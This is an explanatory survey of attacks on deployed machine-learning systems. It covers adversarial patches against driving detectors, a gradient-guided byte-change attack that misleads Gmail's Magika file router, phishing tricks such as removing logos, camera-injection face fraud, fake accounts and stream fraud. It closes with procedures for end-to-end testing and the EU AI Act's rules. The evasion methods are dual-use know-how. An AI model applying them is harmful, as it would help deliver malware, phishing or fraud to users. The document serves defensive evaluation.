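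Earlier designers had trained their patches on signs of all sizes equally often, but as a car approaches, a sign looks small for longer than it looks large. At constant speed, the time the sign spends at an apparent size s is proportional to 1/s², so Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to sample sizes in that proportion. They also left out distances too short for the car to stop and distances at which the detector would miss even an unaltered sign.

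| Attack and detector | Frames with the sign hidden: original / redesigned | Runs crossing the line, original | Runs crossing the line, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% / 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% / 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% / 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The table leaves out speeds at which the simulated car crossed the line even without an attack. In the remaining six cases, the attack raised the crossing rate from zero to an average of about 70%, but raised the share of hidden frames by only 17 to 21 percentage points. Each crossing rate comes from ten runs.

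The zero rates for the original attacks also depend on the car's settings. When the simulated car braked more gently, the original FTE attack made it cross the line at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving program. With harder braking, it never did. A published attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs as published and in 82% after a redesign. A high error rate in the model therefore doesn't prove that an attack is dangerous, but some published attacks do cause harm when the whole car is simulated.

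The two sign studies also define success differently. The redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 never hid the sign between 5 and 10 m, but a car going 35 mph was already too close to stop in time. In the commercial tests, the attack would have counted as a failure if the stop sign had appeared on the display at that distance.

### Rules that overrule the model

Some components can reject a model's output. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three complete driving programs (TCP, NEAT and Rails) in the CARLA simulator. The attacker knew the parameters of each program's image model but nothing about its other components, and could place one printed patch in the scene. The patch could be conspicuous because no human was supervising the car.

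Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs, but only after Wong and colleagues adjusted them for the simulator's lighting and the camera's limited resolution. The attack on TCP failed without the lighting adjustment.

Steering attacks were much harder. In TCP and NEAT, the image model predicts a series of points for the car to follow, and a controller turns these into steering commands. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target, a rule makes the controller steer toward that target instead. The patches changed the predicted path as intended, but both cars stayed in their lanes.

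The researchers then switched off TCP's rules, and the patch made the car leave its lane. Switching off NEAT's rules did not have the same effect, probably because its controller damped the change. The researchers calculated that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But the same rules did not prevent a needless stop, which can itself be dangerous in traffic. All the tests took place at two locations in one town, with research programs that no company is known to use on the road.

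Newer planners generate the car's whole path from the camera images. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested several on recorded drives and found that printed patches did far less damage than digital changes to the image. Over a large set of recordings, patches lowered the driving score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%. Digital attacks damaged the same planner badly, so the paper attributes the small loss to the difficulty of designing one patch for every scene. In one recording examined more closely, patches caused frontal collisions but never sent a planner off the road or the wrong way.

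A single patch can change a car's path if the controller closely follows the model's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react.

Few tests yet let the car's own movements change what its camera records next. *AD²* (2026) calls research on attacks against complete driving models under these conditions very limited, and warns that errors can build up from one step to the next. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies an attack that relies on this build-up, in which another vehicle keeps influencing the victim's car over many rounds of perception, planning and control to change its route. An error rate for single frames cannot measure such an attack.

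### One weak model in Gmail's malware scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail checks attachments and shows that a weak model let an attack get past stronger components. The study covers file classification rather than vision or recommendation, but its production evidence is unusually complete because the researchers attacked the model used in the product, sent a malicious file through the live service and helped to deploy a fix.

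Gmail first checks attachments for signatures of known malware. File-type classifiers, including a neural network called Magika, then route each attachment to a scanner for its file type. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and the scanner for Windows programs catches 5% of them. If an attacker gets the router to send 90% of malicious PDFs to the Windows scanner, the share caught falls from 95% to 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14%, although both scanners work as well as before.

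Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so an attacker had white-box access. However large the file, Magika reads only its first, middle and last 512 bytes. The attack works as follows:

1. Find bytes that can change without breaking the file, such as those in a comment.
2. Use the gradient of the loss to find which of these bytes affect Magika's answer most.
3. Try new values for them, and keep the change that does most to push Magika towards a wrong file type.
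4. Repeat until Magika gives the wrong type.

By changing 13 bytes, Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file formats. With more changes, they reached 100%.

These rates measure how often the attack makes the router misclassify a file, not how often malware reaches an inbox. For the end-to-end test, the researchers used one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus programs already missed it. They removed the .pdf extension because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. They also altered the file so that older file-type tools would misidentify it. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled, and it opened normally on Ubuntu 22. On some other systems, the recipient might have to restore the extension first. The test shows that malware could reach an inbox this way, but it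 doesn't measure how often the complete attack succeeds.

The researchers then tried to make the router, Magika, harder to fool. They retrained it from a different random starting point and kept the new parameters secret, which cut the success rate of ten-byte changes from 90% to 35%. But attackers could regain most of that loss by training several surrogate models. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%.

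The final design scrambles the input with a secret key before the model reads it. It splits the input's 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block. More rounds would hide the patterns that the model needs to recognize a file type. An attacker who trained 512 surrogate models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

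The attacker had the original model's parameters but had to rely on surrogates to attack the redesign, so the fall from 90% to 20% does not show that the new model is that much more robust against the same attacker. Someone who obtained the new parameters and key could still fool the model, and an attacker who can test files against it directly does better than one who relies on transfer. Malware can also change more than fifty bytes, since most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes in places that do not affect how the file works.

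### What offline tests of recommenders leave out

Most results on fake profiles come from offline tests on public datasets. A live platform differs from these tests in at least five ways, some of which help the attacker. The live tests of fake co-visits on YouTube and other sites included several of these differences but did not measure their effects separately.

Offline tests count fake accounts but do not measure what they cost. Suppose an account costs $0.50 to create and one in five survives until the platform next trains its model. An attacker who needs 1,000 surviving accounts then has to register 5,000, at a total cost of $2,500. That could be worth paying to promote an expensive product but not a kettle. The fake-profile studies described earlier did not measure the price of accounts or how long they survive, so their hit ratios do not show which attacks would be profitable.

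Researchers have measured abuse filters more than any other part of the system, but mainly on public ratings. A platform also has account and payment records, and may block an account before it rates anything. However, the detection rate alone does not determine how much manipulation remains. A filter that catches 80% of 50 fake accounts leaves ten, and ten were enough for Mao and colleagues' attack to have a small effect on a dataset of book purchases.

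An offline test usually attacks one model that scores every item in the catalogue. On a large platform, an item has to get through both retrieval and ranking. Suppose an attack makes the retrieval model select a product for 30% of users, up from 1%. If the ranking model then puts the product in the top ten for only one in 20 of those users, it appears in 1.5% of users' lists. However, both models may learn from the same fake clicks, so the two stages are not independent safeguards. The live co-visit tests could not show how many items each stage had blocked.

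An attack can fade, depending on when the platform retrains its model. In an offline test, all the fake data is usually present when training starts, and the test ends soon afterwards. On a live platform, genuine clicks keep arriving. If an attacker adds 200 fake clicks to a product that gets 100 genuine ones a day, the fakes make up 67% of its clicks after one day and 17% after ten. If the platform trains only on the last 30 days of data, the fake clicks drop out after 30 days unless the attacker repeats them. Updating the model every hour brings in new clicks sooner, but also gives the attacker faster feedback. The offline studies described earlier measured the effect of training on fake data, but not how long that effect lasts on a live service.

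Real users also respond to what the attack shows them. Suppose a product has 200 fake clicks from 1,000 displays, a click rate of 20%, and the recommender then shows it to 10,000 real users. If 1% of them click, the overall rate falls to 300 / 11,000, or 2.7%, and the product may drop back down the list. If 6% click, the overall rate is 7.3%, and the real clicks can keep the product high on the list even after the platform deletes the fake ones. The hit ratio on the day the product enters the lists is the same in both cases. Neither the offline tests nor the live ones measured how real users responded.

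## What have real attackers done to deployed systems?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, often using the model's parameters or thousands of queries. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* that criminals rarely work this way and mostly use simple tricks. Four of the six researchers worked at companies (Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence), and the paper draws on production data that academics rarely see.

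### Tricks against a phishing detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a security company's detector that judges pages by their appearance. Its image classifiers identify logos, compare the page with genuine sites and look for login forms. The detector then uses a confidence score to block the page, allow it or, if the case is uncertain, send it to analysts.

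The researchers looked at pages aimed at the 40 most-targeted web domains in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed these and stopped after 4,600, when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest of the 4,600 had confused the detector with something unfamiliar, such as a new logo. The table shows the tricks used in the 100 pages. Some pages used more than one.

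| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Layering or tiling forms and images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

These tricks require no knowledge of the model. Blurring, cropping and stretching mislead software that reads text in images, and phishers have used such methods for decades. The model failed in these cases, if only by being unsure.

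The study shows that simple tricks are common, but it is much weaker evidence that optimized attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that one can rarely tell from a finished image whether the attacker computed a gradient or guessed. They also chose the 100 pages by eye, and people cannot see many optimized changes. The sample also excludes pages that the detector confidently accepted, since those never reached the analysts, and a successful optimized attack would be among them.

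### A larger sample of missed pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoided that gap by running published detectors on 451,514 real pages already known to be phishing, collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They then examined 1,000 misses from each of six detectors by hand.

Four of the six detectors rely on logos. About 60% of their misses differed visibly from the genuine brand, for example by having a recoloured logo or no logo. Some of these differences may not have been attempts at evasion. About 11% of the misses were categorised as "outdated", and in those cases the phisher may just have copied an old logo.

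The other 40% looked similar to the genuine brand. Some contained a logo that the detector had located correctly but scored just below its threshold for a match. Ji and colleagues write that such cases "could indicate" adversarial manipulation. One Facebook imitation had changes in areas that may affect the detector but that people are less likely to notice. These cases hint at subtler attacks, but ordinary differences in image quality could also lower a score slightly.

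Ji and colleagues also made their own altered versions of 110 brands' logos and gave the pages lookalike web addresses. The table shows how often two of the detectors still caught the pages.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Optimized with PGD | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

Removing the logo worked far better than PGD against both detectors, so a phisher had little reason to compute adversarial perturbations. But the test did not measure how many people would trust a page without a logo, and a phisher has to fool people as well as detectors.

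### Getting a banned image past Facebook

Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence that Facebook uses against spammers who post banned images. The layers check for automated behaviour, illegitimate access, suspicious activity and, finally, forbidden content. The classifiers that researchers usually attack belong to the last layer. A spammer may therefore gain more by making an account look convincing than by carefully altering an image.

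A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked a post, and the same post may get a different response next time. This makes it hard to search for an adversarial image by querying the system. The paper explains why spammers might avoid optimization, but it gives no figures on how often they get through or which layer fails when they do.

An attack also takes the attacker's time, which research papers often leave out. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, four teams altered ten phishing pages so that all of them evaded seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-placed entrant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but finished on day 12. The winners spent some of their time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in effort.

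### Fraud against face verification

Banks and government services often check a customer's identity by comparing a live video with a stored photograph. Fraudsters can replace the video before it reaches the face-recognition model, which gives them much more freedom to alter the image than using a sticker or printed glasses would.

The largest loss came from an attack on a tax system in China. MITRE (2023), the US research organization behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, puts it at over $77 million. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the catalogue entry, the attackers used a virtual camera app to present a generated video to the face-recognition service. The entry also reports that two people began the scheme in 2018 and sent false invoices through a shell company. The camera path accepted a video that did not come from a live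 camera, and the model then accepted the face in it.

MITRE calls this an "adversarial attack", but the entry describes a fake video of a person rather than a small change calculated to fool the model. An entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is also weaker evidence than a court judgment, because the catalogue includes tests as well as crimes. The number of entries therefore does not show how many crimes have occurred. For example, Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes an entry that a vendor's own testers developed.

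Recent reports describe similar methods but give few details about losses. In 2026, Spanish police arrested a man in the Murcia region whom they accuse of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates. According to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*, he allegedly used live face-swapping software, and a lag in the video exposed his real face. The alleged weak point was again the camera path. The report does not state how many attempts succeeded.

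The security company Group-IB has published larger counts. Between January and August 2025, it recorded 8,065 attempts to pass one financial institution's identity checks for loans, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. It had earlier found over 1,100 attempts at an Indonesian institution. Global Security Mag's *Deepfake Fraud* (2024) reports that the fraudsters there used virtual cameras and that they cloned apps to make one device look like several. Both the camera feed and account creation were therefore weak points.

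Group-IB sells fraud protection, so it benefits from alarming figures, but few others can see its clients' records. Both counts are of attempts, not loans obtained. The $138.5 million often cited for the Indonesian case is an estimate of potential losses across the country.

Other deepfake frauds do not involve face recognition. US prosecutors allege that three men and their accomplices stole about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026 by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, the alleged victims were employees with authority to make payments, and the scheme did not require breaking any biometric system. At one New York bank, an employee approved a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it. The alleged scheme exploited the approval of payments, so these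 losses are not evidence about attacks on vision models.

Face-swapping fraud is hard to classify as either a simple trick or an optimized perturbation, because fraudsters use neural networks to imitate a person but don't need to know anything about the model that checks the face.

### Ten thousand fake listeners

The best-documented case of fake behaviour on a recommendation platform is that of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) reports that he used bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs between 2017 and 2024. He paid people to register accounts under fake names and obtained debit cards under false pretences to pay for the accounts. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October.

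Smith ran up to 10,000 accounts at once on services including Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. In April 2023, the accounts produced 80.9 million streams on YouTube Music family plans, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue on the same plans, according to Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026).

He knew that a sudden rise in plays of one song could attract attention. He wrote in a 2018 email that he needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* If the April streams were spread over 200,000 songs, for example, each song would get only about 13 a day. The accounts were harder to disguise because, even if all 10,000 had been on YouTube Music, each would have had to play about 270 songs a day, or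 more than 13 hours of music at three minutes a song.

These plays earned money because streaming services divide a shared pool of royalties according to each track's share of all streams. Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for 95 million genuine streams, and a fraudster adds 5 million fake ones. The fraudster receives $50,000, and everyone else's income falls by 5%.

Published totals differ because they count different things. Smith must forfeit $8,091,843.64. Your EDM reports that prosecutors put his total earnings at over $14 million, of which more than $8 million was fraudulent. In February 2024, Smith claimed 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musician charged with wire fraud after using thousands of bots*.

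Smith's conviction is strong evidence that the payment rule and the controls on account creation failed, but not that a recommender did. His bots played his songs directly, so he earned royalties whether or not a recommender showed the songs to real listeners. The companies that Microsoft found trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants wanted to influence what people saw, but they used plain written instructions.

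### Would anyone notice an optimized attack?

Few public records describe optimized attacks by criminals. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports no known concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients against systems that detect network intrusions. It cites earlier work rather than a new search, so it adds little independent support.

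Such records contain only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and a phisher whose page gets through has no reason to explain how. Group-IB warns that AI-generated material leaves little forensic trace. A survey cited by Biometric Update found that 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 had noticed a deepfake or other use of AI, though it notes that the true share may be higher. This evidence supports the view that AI-assisted fraud is under-reported, but it is not specific to optimized images.

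Optimized attacks can work on real products, even though there are no known cases of real attackers using them. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes an exercise in which testers used the target model and its data to prepare adversarial inputs offline, then successfully replayed them against the production system. The Gmail researchers also succeeded, using published parameters. Both teams had information about the model that many outsiders lack.

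The claim that attackers don't compute gradients, taken literally, also doesn't cover other forms of optimization. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone attacking a file classifier could try random changes and keep the best one at each step. This still searches systematically for the model's weaknesses, as score-based attacks on image classifiers do.

The strongest reason to expect change is that AI agents may reduce the effort of building attack tools. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued in 2022 that the main effort lay in building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than in optimizing an adversarial example. AI agents can already break some published image defences by working through the code.

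Criminals already buy packaged tools for face fraud. Group-IB found ready-made synthetic identities for up to $15 and face-swapping software for rent at $1,000 to $10,000. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* describes JINKUSU CAM, a program built to defeat live identity checks, although the article relies on a threat-intelligence company for its account. Someone could sell adversarial images in the same way, but the evidence so far concerns face-swapping. Even if adversarial images became easier to compute, phishers would have little reason to switch to them while removing a logo works better than projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for computing such images. They would have more reason to switch if detectors learned to catch the simple tricks.

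## How should a whole deployed system be evaluated against outside attack?

Phishers removed logos, fraudsters replaced camera feeds and a musician registered thousands of fake listeners. Testers who attacked only the model would have missed most of these methods. To evaluate the whole product, testers should start from the harm the company wants to prevent, then look for every way an outsider could cause it.

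### From a named harm to a test

1. Name the harm in terms of people or money. A wrong label is not yet a harm, but a user seeing a banned picture is.
2. Draw the system boundary. List the components, suppliers and staff who can stop the harm or make it worse, and write down what the test leaves out.
3. List the attacker's routes, including those that avoid the model, such as a stolen account.
4. Rank the routes by what each success costs the attacker.
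5. Test the components on the cheapest routes, using adaptive attacks.
6. Run those routes end to end, on the live product or a close copy.
7. Measure how long staff take to notice the attack, stop it and undo its effects.
8. Repeat the affected tests when the model, its data, a threshold or a supplier's component changes, or when a new attack appears.

For step 4, an attacker who pays c per attempt and succeeds with probability p pays c / p per success on average. Suppose an optimized picture costs $2 to prepare and gets past a filter 40% of the time, while a cropped one costs 5 cents and gets past 5% of the time. A success costs $5 with the optimized picture and $1 with the cropped one, so cropping ranks first. If the service also bans the account after every failure, and a new account costs $1, a success costs $6.50 with the optimized picture and $20 with the cropped one. The ranking therefore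 depends on the product's other defences as well as the model.

Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Gmail. They argue that developers should make a model expensive enough to attack that other routes of attack are cheaper, even if attackers can still fool the model. After that, the company gains more by defending the cheapest of those other routes.

An end-to-end test shows whether the combined defences stop an attack, but not which one stopped it. Testers can find out by switching off one component at a time. Suppose account checks stop 90% of banned uploads, and an image filter catches 80% of the rest. Together they let 2% through. An attacker with a hijacked account that passes the checks would get 20% through, so a good overall result can depend heavily on one component.

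In step 7, an average time to detection is misleading if it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. If staff catch eight of ten test attacks within two hours and never notice the other two, the average for the eight looks excellent, so the company should also report the share of attacks that went unnoticed. The staff on duty should not know when the test will happen, but a manager has to know so that nobody calls the police.

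### What the measures count

| Measure | Level | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Model | Images classified correctly under a stated attack | What the product does with a wrong label |
| Queries | Model | Requests the attacker sends before succeeding | The price of accounts, and bans |
| Hit ratio | Model | Users with the target item in their top-k list | Fraud checks, and whether anyone clicks |
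| Harm per attempt | System | Average harm over all attempts, including failures | Who bears the harm |
| Attacker's cost | System | Money and working time per success | Attackers who don't care about cost |
| Time to detection | System | Time from the first hostile act to the alarm | Time needed to undo the damage |
| Harm to honest users | System | Genuine people blocked, delayed or ranked lower | Harm from attacks that get through |

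An attack with a higher success rate can do less harm. If 2% of banned pictures get through and each gets 500 views, the harm averages ten views per attempt. If 10% get through but staff remove each one after 20 views, it averages two.

A company needs to measure harm to honest users alongside the other three system-level measures, because otherwise an image filter that deleted every upload could pass the test.

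### Two worked plans

The table applies the procedure to a shop's recommender and to the photo-sharing site described earlier, where reviewers check uploads that score between 0.5 and 0.95. The limits are examples, and each company would have to choose its own.

| | Image filter | Shop's recommender |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Users see a banned picture | Shoppers see a product because its seller faked demand |
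| **Boundary** | Account checks, resizing, classifier, thresholds, reviewers, user reports | Registration, payments, logs, retrieval, ranking, retraining, abuse team |
| **Routes through the model** | Cropped or blurred pictures; pictures optimized on a surrogate | Fake clicks and reviews; altered product pictures and text |
| **Routes that avoid it** | A hijacked account whose uploads skip the filter; swapping the picture after approval | False complaints that get a rival's listing removed; bribing staff who choose featured products |
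| **Component test** | Share of altered banned pictures scoring below 0.95, and below 0.5 | Hit ratio after retraining; share of fake accounts caught |
| **Claim** | On every tested route, fewer than 2% of banned pictures reach more than 100 users | For at least 95% of products, $1,000 of fake accounts buys less exposure than $1,000 of advertising |
| **Metric** | Views before removal | Extra top-ten displays in 30 days, compared with similar untouched products |
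| **Pass condition** | None of 150 pictures on any route exceeds 100 views, and the site wrongly deletes at most four of 10,000 harmless uploads | None of 60 products gains 100,000 displays, and the shop wrongly restricts at most four of 10,000 genuine customers |
| **Retest after** | A new classifier, threshold or file format | A new model, data source or registration rule |

To test the image filter, the testers first get a fixed budget to prepare, such as $500 and 1,000 trial uploads. They then fix their methods and run 150 counted attempts on each route, using different pictures and accounts. If each attempt on a route had a 2% chance of success, all 150 would fail only 4.8% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.048), so a site with a route that weak would be unlikely to pass. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so the testers cannot upload one picture 150 times.

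The testers can use pictures that are legal but that the site bans, such as weapon advertisements, and show them only to test accounts. They then use the time each picture stayed online to estimate how many views it would have had. If an ordinary post gets 20 views an hour, the site has five hours to remove a picture before it would have reached 100 users.

The five-hour limit makes the review queue part of the test. If reviewers can check 1,000 pictures a day and an attacker sends 5,000 a day that score between 0.5 and 0.95, the queue grows by 4,000 a day. If the site hides uploads until a reviewer has checked them, the backlog delays honest users' pictures. If it publishes them first, banned pictures stay up longer. A model-level test would not detect either problem, because the length of the queue doesn't affect the classifier's scores.

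The limit on wrongly deleted uploads also accounts for sampling error. If a random sample of 10,000 contains four mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. On a site with a million uploads a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 1,000 wrongly deleted pictures daily, so the company may want a stricter limit and a quick appeal process.

The shop can use its advertising price to set a limit on how many displays an attack on its recommender should gain for a given sum. If the shop charges $10 for 1,000 displays, $1,000 buys 100,000. A seller who would get fewer by spending $1,000 on fake accounts would do better to advertise. But advertising is not an alternative for a seller whose counterfeit goods the shop refuses to advertise, or for one who wants to push a rival down the list. The shop needs stricter limits for those cases.

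The testers first register a few hundred accounts to learn what they cost and how many last until the next retraining. At $0.50 per account and a survival rate of one in five, as in the earlier example, $1,000 buys 400 surviving accounts. They add the activity of 400 accounts to the data for a separate copy of the recommender, with the abuse filter running, and use that copy to serve 1% of shoppers. They multiply the number of times the promoted product is displayed by 100 to estimate the effect on the whole shop. Serving only 1% of shoppers limits the number of people affected, but understates the feedback from real clicks because most shoppers never see the promoted product.

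Recovery time can decide whether the shop passes, even if detection time stays the same. Suppose an attack gains a product 5,000 extra displays a day, and staff notice after four days. If retraining removes the effect three days later, the product has gained 35,000 displays and the shop passes. If retraining takes another 20 days instead, the product has gained 120,000 displays and the shop fails.

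If testers choose 60 products at random, a shop where the attack exceeds the limit for 5% of products would pass only 4.6% of the time. But a seller can choose the product, so the testers should also try the most vulnerable ones, such as new products with few clicks. One failure among those would be worth fixing even if the random sample passed.

### Why test the model at all?

End-to-end tests are slow and expensive. The shop's plan takes at least a month, whereas AutoAttack can test a large image classifier in a few hours. A developer choosing between ten classifiers can test all ten with AutoAttack and run the full plan only on the best.

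Model-level tests are also easier to repeat. A developer can keep the images, attack and budget fixed, change one training setting and see whether robust accuracy improves. In a live service, users, fraud rules and suppliers' components change between tests, so a better result may not be due to the new model.

A car-maker has to choose a detector before it has a car to test, and a company that publishes a model may never know which products will use it. The developers of Magika, the model Gmail uses to identify file types, had warned that it was not designed to resist adversarial attacks. Nasr and colleagues report that Gmail still came to rely on it for some file types because it was more accurate than the older tools. A white-box test could have measured how vulnerable the model was to such attacks before Gmail adopted it.

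Component results also help explain a system's failures. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of the altered pictures and reviewers miss 20%. If their mistakes were independent, 2% would get past both. If 8% get past both in the end-to-end test, the same pictures probably mislead both, and adding reviewers may not help much.

A system that relies on a strong safeguard to protect a weak model can also become vulnerable when somebody changes the safeguard. For example, some cars remember the signs they detect, which may protect them from attacks that hide a stop sign, but a software update could shorten that memory. With a record of the detector's own weaknesses, the engineers would know that the update needs a new test.

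### Practitioners' views on robustness audits

An audit goes beyond testing because the auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports the company's claim. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, asked what such audits should include. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

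Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were 4 or 5. The researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported, meaning that at least 75% of each one's ratings were 4 or 5 and the median was at least 4. The other two had somewhat less support. Two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover models, data and services from outside suppliers, so after the survey the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

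Several requirements match steps in the procedure above. Auditors should define the claim and the system's boundary, justify anything they exclude, and trace selected failures through the model, software, infrastructure and people. Companies should monitor the deployed system against set thresholds and reassess it when the data, model or attacks change. The added requirement is that auditors state how a supplier's component could fail and what they were unable to inspect, which would have been relevant to a product that adopted Magika.

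The survey measured whether respondents agreed that auditors should do more, and agreeing required nothing of them. Owotogbe and colleagues state that nobody has yet evaluated how effective the requirements are in real audits. The sample may also favour auditing, because the researchers found many candidates by searching GitHub for terms such as "adversarial robustness", and only 8.3% of the 1,720 people they invited responded.

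A stronger study would give two groups of auditors the same products with planted weaknesses. One group would follow the requirements and the other its usual method. The researchers could then compare how many weaknesses each group found, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers to address adversarial examples, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient when unauthorised outsiders try to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", providers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality.

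Article 15 requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it does not set a perturbation budget, a test or a minimum score. A provider therefore has to decide which attackers to consider and what counts as success. The July 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the wording on adversarial examples, which is the same in a later copy published by the Future of Life Institute.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that "robustness" in machine learning covers both deliberate attacks and ordinary changes in the data. Article 15 of the Act deals with errors and faults under robustness but puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so engineers may look under the wrong heading for the duty to address them. The article also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs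 influence later inputs.

The Act defines high-risk systems in two ways. Annex III lists uses in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover, such as a medical device, toy or lift. An ordinary photo filter or shop recommender falls under neither annex, so Article 15 would not normally apply to the two worked examples.

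Some products under Annex I are also not subject to the full set of duties. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of that annex, which limits the Act's direct application. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicle-approval law was already in Section B, so Article 15 does not directly cover a car's road-sign detector either.

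### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main high-risk duties, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. *Article 113*, as amended, gives both dates. They do not depend on when the technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

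Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the high-risk standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so companies that follow it are not thereby presumed to comply with Article 15. The other standards were still in development that month.

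The draft standard for Article 15's cybersecurity duties is prEN 18282, published for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It has clauses on adversarial testing, the attacker's knowledge, red-team tests, repeat tests during a system's life, and criteria for passing. Providers can use another measure in place of a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if they justify it. According to the draft, no set of measures can eliminate every risk.

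The draft standard prEN 18282 defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which may not describe a missing logo or a large patch. Its definition of model evasion is broader and could include both. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a company that tested only what prEN 18282 covers could miss an attack through a stolen password or a hijacked account, even if that was the attacker's easiest route.

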